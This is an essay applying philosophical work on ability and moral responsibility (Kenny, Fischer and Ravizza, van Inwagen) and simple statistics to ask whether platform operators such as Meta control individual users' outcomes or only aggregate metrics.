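# Controlling the total without controlling the individual result in algorithmic systems

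## Operators, metrics and descriptions of outcomes

Social media feeds, credit models and content filters produce results for one person at a time, but the organisations that run them largely manage them by totals. They change the software for everyone, then check whether total viewing, lending or measured harm moved the way they wanted. Often nobody in the organisation chose or knows how the change affected a particular person.

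Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) describes the company's largest single improvement so far to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos. The new version responds faster and makes deeper use of each user's history to predict what that user will like. Meta credited it with a rise of 15 basis points (0.15 per cent) in Instagram sessions, or 15 more visits to the app for every 10,000. Video viewing on Facebook in the United States and Canada grew by over 10 per cent in a year, which Meta also attributed to better ranking. Both the figures and the explanations for them are Meta's own.

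Suppose that after the release a user named Ana sees her Reels in a new order, and one evening she watches a video about repairing clocks. Nobody at Meta decided that she should watch it. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, the software that suggests posts "automatically determines" what appears in a person's feed and in what order. It does this by predicting what the person will engage with, and many such predictions about Ana led to the clock video. For Reels, the predictions listed in Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* include how likely a person is to leave a video within three seconds and how likely they are to reuse its audio in a video of their own. The second prediction is based partly on how often the person has clicked on audio links before.

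The operator of such a system is the organisation that chooses how it runs. A setting is anything the operator can choose that affects many people's results at once, such as the weight of predicted viewing time in a ranking formula, the score at which a lender refuses an application, or the objective on which engineers train a model. An individual outcome is what happens to one identified person, such as the clock video for Ana or the refused loan for her neighbour. An aggregate metric is a number computed from many individual outcomes, usually a total, an average or a rate. An override is an intervention that determines one person's outcome directly, outside the general settings, as when a bank manager approves by hand an application the scoring model had refused.

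A rule that applies to everyone is a setting rather than an override, however much it determines for each person. Instagram does not recommend Reels longer than three minutes to new audiences, according to The Straits Times' *Instagram ramps up video strategy in escalating TikTok, YouTube rivalry*. This setting means Ana will not be recommended a four-minute Reel from a creator who is new to her, but it does not determine which shorter Reel she will be recommended. On a page called "Your Algo", Instagram also lets users type instructions about what they want to see, so Ana can influence her individual outcome without the operator making any decision about her.

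### Totals and the people in them

The relation between an aggregate metric and the outcomes beneath it runs in one direction. Write x₁ for what happens to the first person, x₂ for what happens to the second, and so on up to xₙ. The metric M is a function of the whole list:

M = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Anyone who fixes every entry in a list also fixes M, because a function returns a single value for a given list, but fixing M does not fix the entries, because many lists share the same value. If Ana watches for 10 minutes, Ben for 20 and Chloe for 30, the total is 60 minutes. The total is also 60 if Ana watches for 30 minutes, Ben for 10 and Chloe for 20, or if Ana watches for an hour and the others don't watch at all. The number of possibilities grows very fast with the number of people. A video that reaches exactly five people out of ten could have reached any of 252 different groups, and one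 that reaches fifty out of a hundred could have reached any of about 10²⁹.

A total limits individual results somewhat. If three people watched for a combined 60 minutes, none of them watched for 61. At its extremes, a metric can determine every outcome it counts. For example, a measured harm rate of exactly zero means the measurement found no harm to anyone. Between the extremes, individual results can usually vary widely without changing the metric.

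Meta told investors that more resharing and more time spent are strong indicators of a better match between content and users. That may well be true on average, but total viewing time can rise while a large minority of users get a feed that suits them worse, as long as the others watch enough to make up the difference. Similarly, Meta said that over half of the content it recommends in the Instagram feed is now less than a day old. This is true of all the recommendations taken together, but some users may see hardly anything that new.

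An operator can move a total without picking the individual outcomes, partly because of ordinary statistics. If a million people each have a 10 per cent chance of watching a certain video to the end, independently of one another, the expected number of complete viewings is 100,000, with a standard deviation of 300. The actual number will therefore almost always fall within 1 per cent of the forecast, but the same model predicts only that any one person will probably not finish the video. If a new ranking raises everyone's chance to 11 per cent, the expected total rises by 10,000, far more than chance variation would produce, while the forecast for each person barely changes. Real users are not independent, because they send videos to each other, and real totals vary more than this. The total is still more predictable than the individual result in most large systems, though not in all.

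The gap can exist without chance, however. A ranking program may use no randomness, so that the settings, the available videos and Ana's history fully determine the order it returns. The operator still did not select that order, because nobody considered Ana's history when choosing the settings. Anthony Kenny's examples of the dartboard and the playing cards illustrate a similar gap, between the ability to bring about one or another of several results and the ability to bring about a particular one.

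### One action, several descriptions

If someone asks whether Meta meant Ana to see the clock video, the natural reply is that it meant her to see something she would watch. This reply depends on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's argument in *Intention* (1957) that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Donald Davidson, whose account of action became the standard rival to hers, rejected much of what she thought but kept this idea, as Hunter notes in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*.

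Davidson's own example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, is about a woman who comes home, flips the switch and turns on the light, which alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. She flipped the switch and turned on the light intentionally, but she did not alert the burglar intentionally. On Davidson's view she did only one thing, a movement of her hand, and "flipping the switch", "turning on the light" and "alerting the burglar" are three descriptions of it. Swapping one description for another after the word "intentionally" can therefore turn a true sentence, such as "she intentionally flipped the switch", into a false one, such as "she intentionally alerted the burglar".

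Philosophers dispute whether there is only one action here. An earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers the alternatives, including the view that flipping the switch generates further, distinct actions. The dispute matters little for operators, because the woman intended to turn on the light and did not intend to alert anyone, whether she performed one act with three descriptions or three separate acts.

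In the burglar case, the unintended description brings in a further effect, but descriptions can also differ only in how specific they are. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, includes a passage in which Anscombe gives an example: a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing Smith's plank is not something he does in addition to sawing the plank. Similarly, "a view" and "Ana's view of this video" describe one event, which the metric counts under the first description and Ana experiences under the second. An operator may also aim at a description between these two, such as "a view by someone in Canada" or "a view of a video less than a day old", without aiming at Ana.

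Davidson identified actions with movements of a body, and Meta has no body, so applying his account to a company requires the assumption that the decisions of its staff are the company's acts. People ordinarily talk this way, as do lawyers. On that assumption, Meta raised sessions intentionally and showed Ana the clock video unintentionally. Showing her the video was still something Meta did, because the effects of what an agent intentionally does supply further true descriptions of what the agent did. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect. The fact that nobody chose Ana's result therefore tells us something about the operator's intention, but it doesn't settle whether the operator brought the result about or could have chosen it if it had wished to.

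### From intention to control

For these systems, control means the capacity to bring something reliably to the state one aims at. Intending a result does not guarantee control over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with the example of intending to complete the entry by the end of the month. Much can go wrong before such a text is finished.

Getting the intended result is not enough for control either. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman intended the death and his shot caused it, but he had no real control over it, because the victim would have survived if the pigs had been elsewhere. Philosophers have proposed several explanations of why such a killing is not intentional. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser require the result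 to follow the agent's plan, and the gunman's plan did not include the stampede.

Other philosophers require sensitivity and feedback, and they apply this condition to a companion case about a climber. He wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, so his movements were not adjusting to what the task needed. These conditions began as parts of a theory of intentional action, but they also apply well to control. Intention becomes control when the result would still have come about in somewhat different circumstances, typically because the agent notices deviations and corrects for them.

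Meta reported both kinds of rise on its call with investors. WhatsApp, its messaging service, reached a record of 30 million messages a second during the final of the football World Cup. Meta no doubt welcomed the record, but it had no control over the match. If Meta's account is right, the increase in Instagram sessions was different, because it resulted from a change that engineers made for that purpose and can presumably make again. Meta also gets feedback by testing its ranking changes. A company that tests a new ranking, measures the effect and withdraws the change when the number falls has at least the beginnings of control over that number.

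A company can also control a result without intending it. Somebody there may be able to place a particular video at the top of Ana's feed and never think of doing so. The company then controls Ana's feed in one respect, although nobody there has any intention about her. Evidence that nobody chose a result therefore doesn't show that nobody could have chosen it. Showing that requires evidence about what the operator is able to do.

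John Martin Fischer, a philosopher who works on moral responsibility, distinguishes two kinds of control, one of which he calls guidance control. An agent has guidance control when the conduct comes from the agent's own decision process and that process responds to reasons, whether or not any alternative was available. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) gives the example of a driver who steers right in a car that, unknown to him, would have gone right whatever he tried. He still guides the car, but he would not if a sneeze had made him jerk the wheel.

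Regulative control includes the power to bring about a different result. A driver with working steering has it because he could have turned left, but the driver with the broken steering does not.

Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control. He applies this to the consequences of actions as well as to actions themselves, whether a consequence is a single concrete event or a state of affairs that different events could have realised. The ability to bring something to the state one aims at is closer to regulative control, because it includes states the agent might have aimed at but did not. For example, an operator could guide a total upwards and be unable to bring it down again.

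### Four questions about any operator

Two operators can report the same change in a metric but have very different relationships to the people it measures. Four questions distinguish these cases.

1. What does the operator set? For the Reels release it was the design of a ranking model and the depth of history that the model draws on, for everyone at once. Elsewhere it may be a threshold, a training objective or a limit on some quantity.

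2. How reliably does the aggregate metric follow the setting? A single rise after a single change is weak evidence, since the pigs may have done it. Repeated tests against an unchanged comparison group are much better, and so is success at moving the number both up and down.

3. What does the setting leave open for each person? A rule against recommending long videos to new audiences closes off some individual outcomes and leaves a vast number possible. A harm rate of zero, if anyone could hold it there, would leave no one exposed to the harm in question.

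4. Could an override settle one person's outcome? If so, the operator has a power over Ana that it does not ordinarily use, and the number of people matters to how much that power amounts to. Instagram has 2 billion daily users. A team that could arrange any one of those feeds by hand could not arrange all of them.

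## Kenny's dartboard and playing cards

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities* (1976) that being able to do something is different from its being possible that one will do it. Some logicians had hoped to treat ability as a kind of possibility, governed by the ordinary logic of possibility. On their account, "Jones can speak German" means that it is possible for Jones to make himself understood in German. Kenny rejected this account partly because of two examples, one about cards and one about darts. An operator that can set a total but not Ana's result is in much the same position as the players in those examples.

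Mandelkern (2024) quotes both examples in *Week 1*, a handout for a seminar at New York University. Kenny can pick a card that is either black or red from a face-down pack on request, but he cannot pick a red one on request, or a black one. Similarly, a darts player may be skilled enough to be sure of hitting the board, but not of obeying the command "Hit the top half" or "Hit the bottom half".

Fusco (2020), in *Agential Free Choice*, merges the two examples into an enormous board of small red and black tiles. If the tiles are much smaller than the thrower's usual error, aiming at a red tile makes hitting red hardly more likely than aiming at a black one does. The thrower will hit red or black but cannot choose which.

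The pattern in all these cases is that

"can (A or B)" does not entail "can A or can B".

In the standard logic of possibility, a statement is possible if it is true in at least one possible world, meaning one of the relevant ways things could go. If "the card is red or black" is true in some possible world, the card in that world is either red or black, so at least one of the two colours is possible. Ability does not follow this pattern, so Kenny concluded that no logic of this kind could capture it.

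Kenny also denied that doing something once proves that one can do it. He was never sure whether "seize" was an exception to the "i before e" rule, so he guessed, and half the time he spelled the word correctly without being able to spell it. He made an exception for tasks too difficult to do by luck, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. Most aggregate metrics are easier to move by luck than that.

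### Some action, every result

Mark Brown (1988), in *On the logic of ability*, took up the card example but kept possible worlds. On his analysis, an agent has an ability if some available action leads to the result in every way things could go once the agent takes it. Boylan, in *Abilities and Success*, attributes an equivalent view to John Horty and Nuel Belnap, who published theirs in 1995. Write R(a) for the set of results that an action a leaves open, and E for the set of results the agent aims at. Then:

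the agent can bring about E if, for some available action a, R(a) ⊆ E

The symbol ⊆ means that every member of R(a) is also a member of E, so the action keeps the result inside E.

Suppose Kenny's only relevant action is to draw a card from the face-down pack. The card could be red or black, so R(draw) = {red, black}. If he aims at "red or black", then E is also {red, black}. Every result of drawing is in E, so he can bring about "red or black". If he aims at red, then E is {red}. R(draw) includes black, which is not in E, so drawing does not guarantee red. For the same reason, it does not guarantee black. So "can (red or black)" is true, but "can red" and "can black" are both false, and the inference fails.

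The inference fails for ability because of the word "every". Several results can all lie within two sets combined without all lying within either one. Possibility requires only a single result, and a single result that lies within the combined sets must lie within at least one of them, so the inference holds for possibility.

An aggregate target is a set of this kind. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are the only users, and the operator wants their combined viewing to total between 55 and 65 minutes. The target is the set of lists (x₁, x₂, x₃) of their viewing times whose sum falls in that range. In some of these lists Ana watches for more than 20 minutes, and in others she doesn't. Suppose a certain ranking always produces a total in the range but leaves open how the viewing divides among the three, so that either kind of list could result. The operator can bring about the target by using this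 ranking. But if it has no other action, it can neither ensure that Ana watches for more than 20 minutes nor ensure that she doesn't.

The claim that controlling the total means controlling the individuals becomes much less believable as the number of people grows. Boylan imagines a poor darts player who always hits the board, which is divided into a million numbered regions. The player knows that the dart will land in one of these regions. If it followed that he could hit region 1, or could hit region 2, and so on, there would be some point on the board that he could hit on this throw. Boylan calls this an incredible boast. An operator that claimed to control each feed because it controlled the total would be making the same kind of boast, with far more possible outcomes.

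The logic shows only that control of the total does not guarantee control over individuals, not that any real operator lacks it. The operator in the example would have both kinds of control if one of its actions always kept the total in range and Ana's viewing at 20 minutes or less. Whether a real operator has both depends on the actions available to it.

The answer can depend on what the operator knows. Suppose the third card from the left happens to be red. Kenny can take the third card, and given the order of the pack, doing so can only lead to red. Does that mean he can draw a red card? Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) discuss a similar case in *Agentive Modals*, which they credit to Timothy Williamson. Lizzie faces 100 buttons, one of which wins a prize, and she does not know which. She can press any button, but it would be odd for her to say that she can win. A bystander who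 knows the winning button might still say, "Lizzie can win the prize; she just has to push the seventh button."

Mandelkern and colleagues conclude that "can" has a subjective reading, which depends on what the agent knows, and an objective one, which depends on the facts. An operator is often in Lizzie's position. It could remove any video on its service, and one of those videos is about to upset Ana. In the objective sense the operator can spare her, but in the subjective sense it can't until it finds out which video would upset her.

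One weakness of the "some action, every result" formula is that it counts inevitable results as things the agent can bring about. Kenny held that the President of the United States has the power to destroy Moscow, but not the power to bring it about that Moscow is either destroyed or not destroyed. Under the formula, the President has the second power too, because any action would achieve that result. Likewise, every operator could "bring it about" that total viewing time is zero or more. To count as control of a total, an ability must also include some other action that would let the total leave the target. Kenny has such an alternative with the cards, since he can decline to draw one.

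Another weakness concerns what an agent can't avoid. If "can" means that some action guarantees the result, then "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie" means that none of her actions guarantees that she won't eat one. Mandelkern and colleagues object that this is much too weak, because the sentence means she will eat another cookie whatever she tries. This matters for harm because an operator may have no setting that guarantees Ana will never see a harmful video, and yet she may never see one.

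### Does "can" distribute after all?

Mandelkern and colleagues replace the formula with what they call the act conditional analysis. On this view, someone can do a thing if there is some practically available action such that, if they tried to do it, they would do the thing. The action they try need not be the thing itself. For example, a healthy man can breathe normally for five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and disrupt it. He would breathe normally if he tried to do something else, such as work on a paper.

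This analysis makes Kenny's inference valid for a particular occasion. The theory selects a single way things would go if Leo drew a card now, in which the card is either red or black. So it is true that Leo can draw a red card now or that he can draw a black one now. Mandelkern and colleagues add that there may be no fact about which of the two he can do. But they agree with Kenny that the inference fails for general abilities. Leo can generally draw a card that is red or black, but he can't generally draw a red one, and he can't generally draw a black one.

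An operator's control over a metric has to work week after week, so it is a general ability, and the reply concedes Kenny's point about general abilities. Even on a single evening, the reply gives the operator very little. Perhaps either Meta can show Ana the clock video tonight or it can show her something else first, but if nothing settles which of these is true, nobody at Meta can use this to choose what to show her.

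Boylan later revised the account he co-wrote. He argues that before the throw, even "I can hit the top or I can hit the bottom" does not seem true, but after a lucky hit, it is very hard to deny that the thrower was able to hit what he hit. On his revised theory, past success entails past ability, but knowing that one will get one of two results does not entail being able to get either. So once Ana has watched the clock video, people may fairly say that Meta was able to show it to her. This follows from the fact that Meta did show it to her, so it is no evidence that anyone could have picked the video beforehand.

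Schwarz argues in *Ability and Possibility* that "can" is ambiguous. In the sense he calls effective, performing an act by accident is enough to prove the ability. The stronger sense, which he calls transparent, requires more. Effective "can" distributes over "or", unlike transparent "can". If Sam can hit the board in the effective sense, she can hit the top half or she can hit the lower half. Schwarz thinks possible worlds can account for both senses, as long as context helps decide what counts as performing the act. He disagrees with Kenny about logic, but his argument doesn't undermine Kenny's examples. Control has to be reliable, so it requires the transparent sense.

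Linguists have collected many sentences in which "can" does seem to distribute. Willer's *Two Puzzles about Ability Can* gives the example "We can speak Dutch or French with each other", which strongly suggests that we can speak Dutch and that we can speak French. This goes beyond distribution, which requires only one of the two. Linguists call it a free choice inference, after sentences such as "You may pick an apple or a pear". Willer also points out that Kenny's puzzle disappears if we talk about the dart rather than the thrower. If the dart can hit the board, it can hit the top half or can hit the bottom half. The dart has no skill or aim, so "can" expresses only possibility here.

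Nouwen (2018), in *Free choice and distribution over disjunction*, explains some of these sentences by the absence of luck. If Betty can balance a fishing rod on her nose or on her chin, we infer that she can do each. Fishing rods do not stay upright by accident, so anything Betty does will either reliably balance the rod or reliably drop it. Nouwen shows that distribution is valid for abilities of this kind, but it is not valid for darts, where the same throw may or may not hit the bullseye.

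Nouwen also finds that the absence of luck does not always produce free choice. "Oscar can walk or talk" would be a strange way to announce that a small boy has learned to do both. He thinks the same is true of saying that Betty can balance the rod on her nose or juggle hot potatoes with one hand. Willer disagrees about Betty because, as an answer to someone asking why they should hire her for a party, the sentence would naturally mean that she can do both.

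These examples limit Kenny's claim without refuting it. An inference is invalid if its conclusion can be false when its premise is true, but the conclusion need not always be false. People who speak both Dutch and French have one action that results in Dutch and another that results in French, so they can do each even on Brown's analysis. An operator that can block a named video for a named user is in a similar position, if the block always works. But if the operator can only adjust a ranking weight, it has no such pair of actions for Ana, and Kenny's examples are the better comparison.

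Fusco tries to explain both sets of examples at once. She represents imperfect skill as a margin of error, the greatest possible distance between the tile a thrower aims at and the tile the dart hits. Suppose the tiles are very narrow and numbered in order along a row. A thrower whose margin is one tile can't guarantee hitting an even number, because a dart aimed at tile 50 might land on 49 or 51. The thrower can't guarantee an odd number either, although every tile is one or the other.

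Whether a thrower can guarantee a result depends on how the target numbers are arranged on the board. With a margin of error of two tiles, a thrower who aims at tile 50 is guaranteed a composite number, because the dart will land somewhere from 48 to 52 and none of those numbers is prime. No throw in the same part of the board guarantees a prime, because the primes 47 and 53 both have composite neighbours. A thrower with any finite margin of error can guarantee a positive number by aiming far enough to the right. This suggests one reason why totals are easier to control than individual results. All the totals in a range lie side by side, so a small error usually leaves the operator inside its target. Lists in which Ana sees a certain video are scattered among lists in which she doesn't, so a small error can change whether she sees it.

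Fusco's theory explains free choice sentences by the meaning of "or" under "can". There, "or" picks out whichever of the two alternatives comes true, so "I can hit even or odd" becomes a claim to be able to guarantee each. Only a thrower with no margin of error could make that claim truthfully. Kenny's thrower cannot, though the dart will still land on an even tile or an odd one. Fusco thus accepts Kenny's point about imprecise skill while explaining why "can A or B" so often suggests both "can A" and "can B".

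### A million users

In a large system, the margin of error is usually a matter of probability. Suppose each of a service's million users has an independent 0.001 chance of seeing something harmful in any given week. The operator then introduces a setting that halves this chance to 0.0005.

If n users each independently have a chance p of seeing something harmful, the number who do has an expected value of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). The expected number is 1,000 under the old setting and 500 under the new one, with standard deviations of about 32 and 22. The new total will fall between 400 and 600 in more than 99.99 per cent of weeks, and the old setting would almost never produce a total in that range.

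Brown's formula is not strictly satisfied here, because there is a tiny chance that all million users will see something harmful. We can relax the formula to require only, say, a 99 per cent probability that the result stays in the target. Kenny's inference still fails under this standard, because drawing a card gives a 100 per cent chance of red or black but only a 50 per cent chance of each.

The new setting changes very little for Ana. Her chance of seeing something harmful in a given week falls by one in 2,000, and her chance of seeing nothing harmful rises from 99.9 to 99.95 per cent. If the weeks are also independent, she could expect one harmful view in about 19 years under the old setting and one in about 38 years under the new one. She was already nearly certain to be safe in any particular week, so the operator can take little credit for it. The operator cannot decide under either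 setting whether she will be among the few who see something harmful.

Chance almost entirely determines who is in the unlucky group. If the old setting runs one week and the new one runs the next, the expected number of people who see something harmful in both weeks is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.0005, or 0.5. The total has halved, but nearly everyone who sees something harmful in the second week saw nothing harmful in the first.

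An operator can forecast the total even when users face different risks. Suppose instead that 10,000 users each have a one in ten chance and everyone else has none. The expected total is again 1,000, and the standard deviation is 30 rather than 32. An operator who saw only the total could hardly tell these two situations apart, even though the risk to those 10,000 users is a hundred times higher in the second.

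### One video that many people share

Independence, unlike equal risk, is essential to the calculation. Let ρ be the correlation between any two users' results. The standard deviation of the total is then

√(np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

When ρ is zero, this gives 32, as in the old setting. When ρ is only 0.001, it gives 1,000, which is as large as the expected total. Such a weak correlation would be very hard to notice between Ana and Ben, but a million users form about 500 billion pairs, and the small effects add up.

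A single popular video can easily create this kind of correlation. Suppose that under the old setting each user has a 0.0005 chance per week of seeing something harmful from scattered sources. Also, one week in a hundred, a harmful video spreads so widely that each user has a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. Ana's weekly chance is still almost exactly 0.001, and the expected total is still about 1,000. Suppose also that the new setting halves both the scattered risk and the reach of the popular video. The number of users who see something harmful is then roughly as follows.

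| | Ordinary week (99 in 100) | Week with the popular video (1 in 100) | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old setting | 500 | 50,500 | 1,000 |
| New setting | 250 | 25,200 | 500 |

The averages are the same as in the independent case, but almost no week comes close to them. The standard deviation is now about 5,000 under the old setting and 2,500 under the new one. An operator using the new setting can still expect a total under 300 in nearly 99 weeks out of 100. In the remaining week, it will see as many harmful views as in fifty ordinary weeks under the old setting.

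Such swings also make it hard to learn what a setting does. If the operator compared only average weekly totals, it would need about 500 weeks (nearly ten years) under each setting before the improvement was two standard deviations above what chance alone would be expected to produce. Running both settings at once on different groups of users would be much quicker, because the same video would reach both groups, but one of them half as often. The operator would then know the effect of its setting but still be unable to predict next week's total.

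Dependence between users can also help the operator. If one video accounts for 50,000 harmful views, removing it early prevents nearly all of the week's harm, whereas no single removal makes much difference when the views come from thousands of unrelated videos. But the operator has to know which video to remove, just as Lizzie has to know which button to press.

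## Responsibility for a result that was coming anyway

In the example of a million users, about 500 see something harmful in a week even under the safer setting. If the users' risks are independent, the chance that nobody sees anything harmful is less than one in 10²¹⁷. The operator might argue that it cannot be responsible for the fact that someone came to harm, because someone would have under either setting. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen has long defended a principle that supports this excuse. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza reject the principle, and under their alternative, the answer depends on how the harm is described.

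### Concrete events and states of affairs

In *Ability and Responsibility* (1978), van Inwagen observed that people usually hold each other responsible for the consequences of their acts rather than for the acts themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether a consequence is a concrete event or a state of affairs, so he proposed a principle for each. *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility* (Whiteley, 1992) explains that, under these principles, a person is responsible for a concrete event only if he could have prevented it, and for a state of affairs only if it obtains and he could have prevented it from obtaining.

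Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, call concrete events consequence-particulars and states of affairs consequence-universals. The causal route to a consequence-particular is essential to it, so a different route would have produced a different event. The same consequence-universal can come about by many routes. Suppose the ranking places a distressing video third in Ana's feed on Tuesday and she watches it. Her distress, with this causal history, is a consequence-particular. The fact that Ana is distressed on Tuesday is a consequence-universal, which a message from a friend could have brought about instead.

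The condition in the principle about particulars is easy to meet. If the ranking had placed the same video fifth and Ana had still watched it, the causal route would arguably have been different, and so would the event. An operator can prevent almost any harm in this sense without protecting anyone from harm. The principle about states of affairs is therefore the important one for operators. It also fits their metrics better, since a count of harmful views includes each view regardless of what led to it.

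Van Inwagen supports this second principle with a story that Fischer (1998) retells in *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*. A man who has to take serum upriver to a village stricken by plague gets drunk and misses the only boat. Soon after leaving the dock, the boat hits a rock and sinks, and hundreds of villagers die without the serum. The man behaved badly, but he does not seem responsible for the fact that the villagers died, and a natural explanation is that he could not have prevented it.

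### The mayor and the missile

Fischer and Ravizza agree about the village but not about the explanation. Their main counterexample, "Assassin", follows a pattern that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Sam tells his friend Jack that he plans to murder the mayor, whose progressive taxes he dislikes. Sam has thought about it coolly, and nobody has coerced or hypnotised him. Jack likes the plan but worries that Sam might waver, so he has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that lets Jack monitor him and, at any sign of hesitation, make him decide to kill the mayor and go through with it. Sam could do nothing to stop the device. Sam shoots the mayor without hesitating, and Jack never intervenes.

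The mayor would have died whatever Sam did. Yet Fischer and Ravizza think Sam is plainly responsible both for the shooting and for the fact that the mayor died, because he acted exactly as he would have if Jack had never installed the device.

The philosopher Robert Heinaman worked out how van Inwagen might resist this verdict. Given Jack's preparations, saying that someone shot the mayor amounts to saying that either Sam shot him unprompted or Sam shot him because of the device. Sam could not have made that statement false. He also could not have made it false that either he shot the mayor or grass is green, and he is obviously not responsible for that statement being true. If the two statements are alike, he is not responsible for the first one being true either.

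Heinaman himself thought Sam was responsible. On his account, people are responsible for a state of affairs if they knowingly and intentionally do something that at least partly explains it. Fischer and Ravizza think this makes too many people responsible, and their case "Missile" is meant to show why. Elizabeth has already launched a missile at Washington, D.C. Joan had nothing to do with the launch, but she has a weapon that can deflect the missile. She is too close to the city to push the missile away from it altogether, so she does the only thing she can and pushes it towards a less populous district.

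Joan may well be responsible for which district the missile hit, but she does not seem responsible for its hitting Washington. If Sam's shot helps to explain why the mayor died, Joan's shot helps just as much to explain why the missile hit Washington, so Heinaman's account gives the wrong answer. Her position is the reverse of that of Kenny's darts player, because she can choose the district but cannot influence whether the missile hits the city.

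A satisfactory account must therefore hold Sam responsible for the mayor's death but not Joan for the strike on Washington, even though neither could have prevented the result.

### The two-stage test

Fischer and Ravizza divide the path to a consequence into two stages. The first runs from the agent's decision process to a bodily movement, and the second from that movement to the result in the world. If the whole sequence is responsive, the agent has guidance control of the result, a kind of control that does not require an available alternative.

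Suppose an agent does A through a certain kind of decision process, and A causes a consequence C through a certain kind of external process. The sequence is responsive if there is some other action, A*, that meets both of these conditions:

1. In some possible situation, the same kind of decision process operates, the agent has a reason to do A*, and the agent does A* for that reason.
2. If the agent did A*, the same kind of external process followed, and no new triggering event occurred, C would not happen.

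A triggering event is one that would start a causal sequence leading to C. It can be another person's act or a natural event. It is "new" if it did not happen in the actual case. The second condition excludes new triggering events but holds fixed whatever other people actually did.

In the test of Sam's case, he does not pull the trigger. Jack did not actually use the device, so he does not use it in the test either, and the mayor lives. The process from act to result is therefore sensitive to what Sam does. In the test of Joan's case, she does not fire. Elizabeth actually launched the missile, so the launch stays in place and the missile hits Washington anyway. The process is not sensitive to Joan's act. The cases differ because the other cause was already operating in Joan's case but was only a backup in Sam's.

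Fischer uses the same reasoning to reach a different verdict about the village. In his version, the boat never hits a rock and arrives safely without the drunken man. But if the man had been about to stay sober, someone would have made him get drunk and miss the boat. The man still could not have saved the villagers, but Fischer is inclined to hold him responsible for the fact that they died. If we leave out the intervention, which never happened, they would have lived if he had boarded. In van Inwagen's version, the rock sank the boat, so they would have died even if he had boarded.

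The test also handles Heinaman's argument. If the kind of sequence that led to Sam's shot stays the same but his reasons differ, there are some situations in which he does not shoot. With the device idle, it is then false that he shot the mayor either unprompted or prompted. But no change in his reasons can make it false that either he shot the mayor or grass is green, so the two statements are not alike.

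Responsibility has two requirements besides the test. The agent must not bring about the result solely because he believes it is inevitable, and he must know enough about what he is doing. Fischer and Ravizza say little about the knowledge requirement, which matters a great deal for operators.

The first condition is easy to meet, since a single possible incentive is enough. A company that would change a harmful ranking to protect its revenue, but never to protect its users, would meet it. Whiteley argues that the condition is too weak and that only certain reasons should count. Fischer's later theory also requires that the agent be able to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, and that the decision process be the agent's own rather than the product of secret manipulation.

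### A platform under three descriptions

Fischer and Ravizza write about gunmen and missiles, so applying their test to a platform is an inference from their account. This inference again requires treating a company's decisions as its acts. The first stage is then the process by which staff choose a setting, such as a meeting that reviews test results. The ranking software belongs to the second stage, between the act and the result, so the software does not have to respond to reasons.

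Suppose the operator kept the old setting for a week even though the safer one was ready. About 1,000 of the million users saw something harmful, and Ana was one of them. The staff would have switched if they had seen a good enough reason, such as harm to users, so the first stage is responsive. Whether the second stage is responsive depends on which result we ask about.

Some user or other would almost certainly still have come to harm under the safer setting. For even a 50 per cent chance of a week without any harm, the operator would need to reduce each user's risk to about one in 1.4 million, less than 1/700 of the risk under the safer setting. Suppose that no workable setting, meaning one that leaves the service running roughly as it does now, achieves this. People have already uploaded the harmful videos, so the test keeps the uploads in place, just as it keeps Elizabeth's launch. Someone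 then comes to harm whichever workable setting the staff choose. Like Joan, the staff have neither guidance control nor regulative control over whether anyone comes to harm.

This conclusion depends heavily on the word "workable". Fischer and Ravizza require only that some other action would have prevented the result, and closing the service would have prevented every harm on it. A company that could close the service therefore has both kinds of control over whether anyone comes to harm there, and van Inwagen's principle does not excuse it either. The staff who choose between settings resemble Joan, but the company that decided to run the service is more like Elizabeth. This does not settle whether the company deserves blame because, as Whiteley explains, the theory identifies who is a candidate for praise or blame, and one can be responsible for something morally neutral.

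By contrast, the operator does control the number of people harmed. More than 600 users came to harm, and under the safer setting the number would almost certainly have been lower than 600. The second stage is therefore sensitive to the operator's choice, which gives the operator guidance control. The operator also has regulative control, because it could have lowered the number by choosing the safer setting.

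Whether the operator had control depends on the threshold, though. In the earlier example, during the week with the popular video, far more than 600 people would have come to harm under either setting, so the operator could not control whether the number exceeded 600. It could still control whether the number exceeded 30,000, because only the safer setting would have kept it below that.

The test establishes that the operator's choice made a difference to the result, but control in the sense of reliably reaching a target requires more. Suppose exactly 1,013 users came to harm. Almost any change of setting would have produced a different number, so the sequence passes the test. But the operator could not have aimed at 1,013, because even under the old setting, with independent risks, no exact number had much more than a 1 per cent chance.

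Finally, given that Ana came to harm, the chance that the safer setting would have spared her depends on how it prevents harm. If it prevents half of all harmful views more or less at random, the chance is 50 per cent. The test depends on whether the harm would have happened and has no rule for such chances. If the setting instead reshuffles everyone's feed, so that Ana's new risk does not depend on what she saw before, it would almost certainly have spared her. If the ranking program has no randomness, there is a definite answer for Ana, but the staff would have to run the program on her history to find it.

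An override avoids this uncertainty. The operator could have blocked the video for Ana, and would have done so if, for example, she had warned it that such videos made her ill. If the block works, both conditions are met. So the operator passes the test for the fact that Ana came to harm, and in the objective sense of "can" it could have prevented the harm. Like Lizzie in front of her hundred buttons, it lacked the knowledge to use that power.

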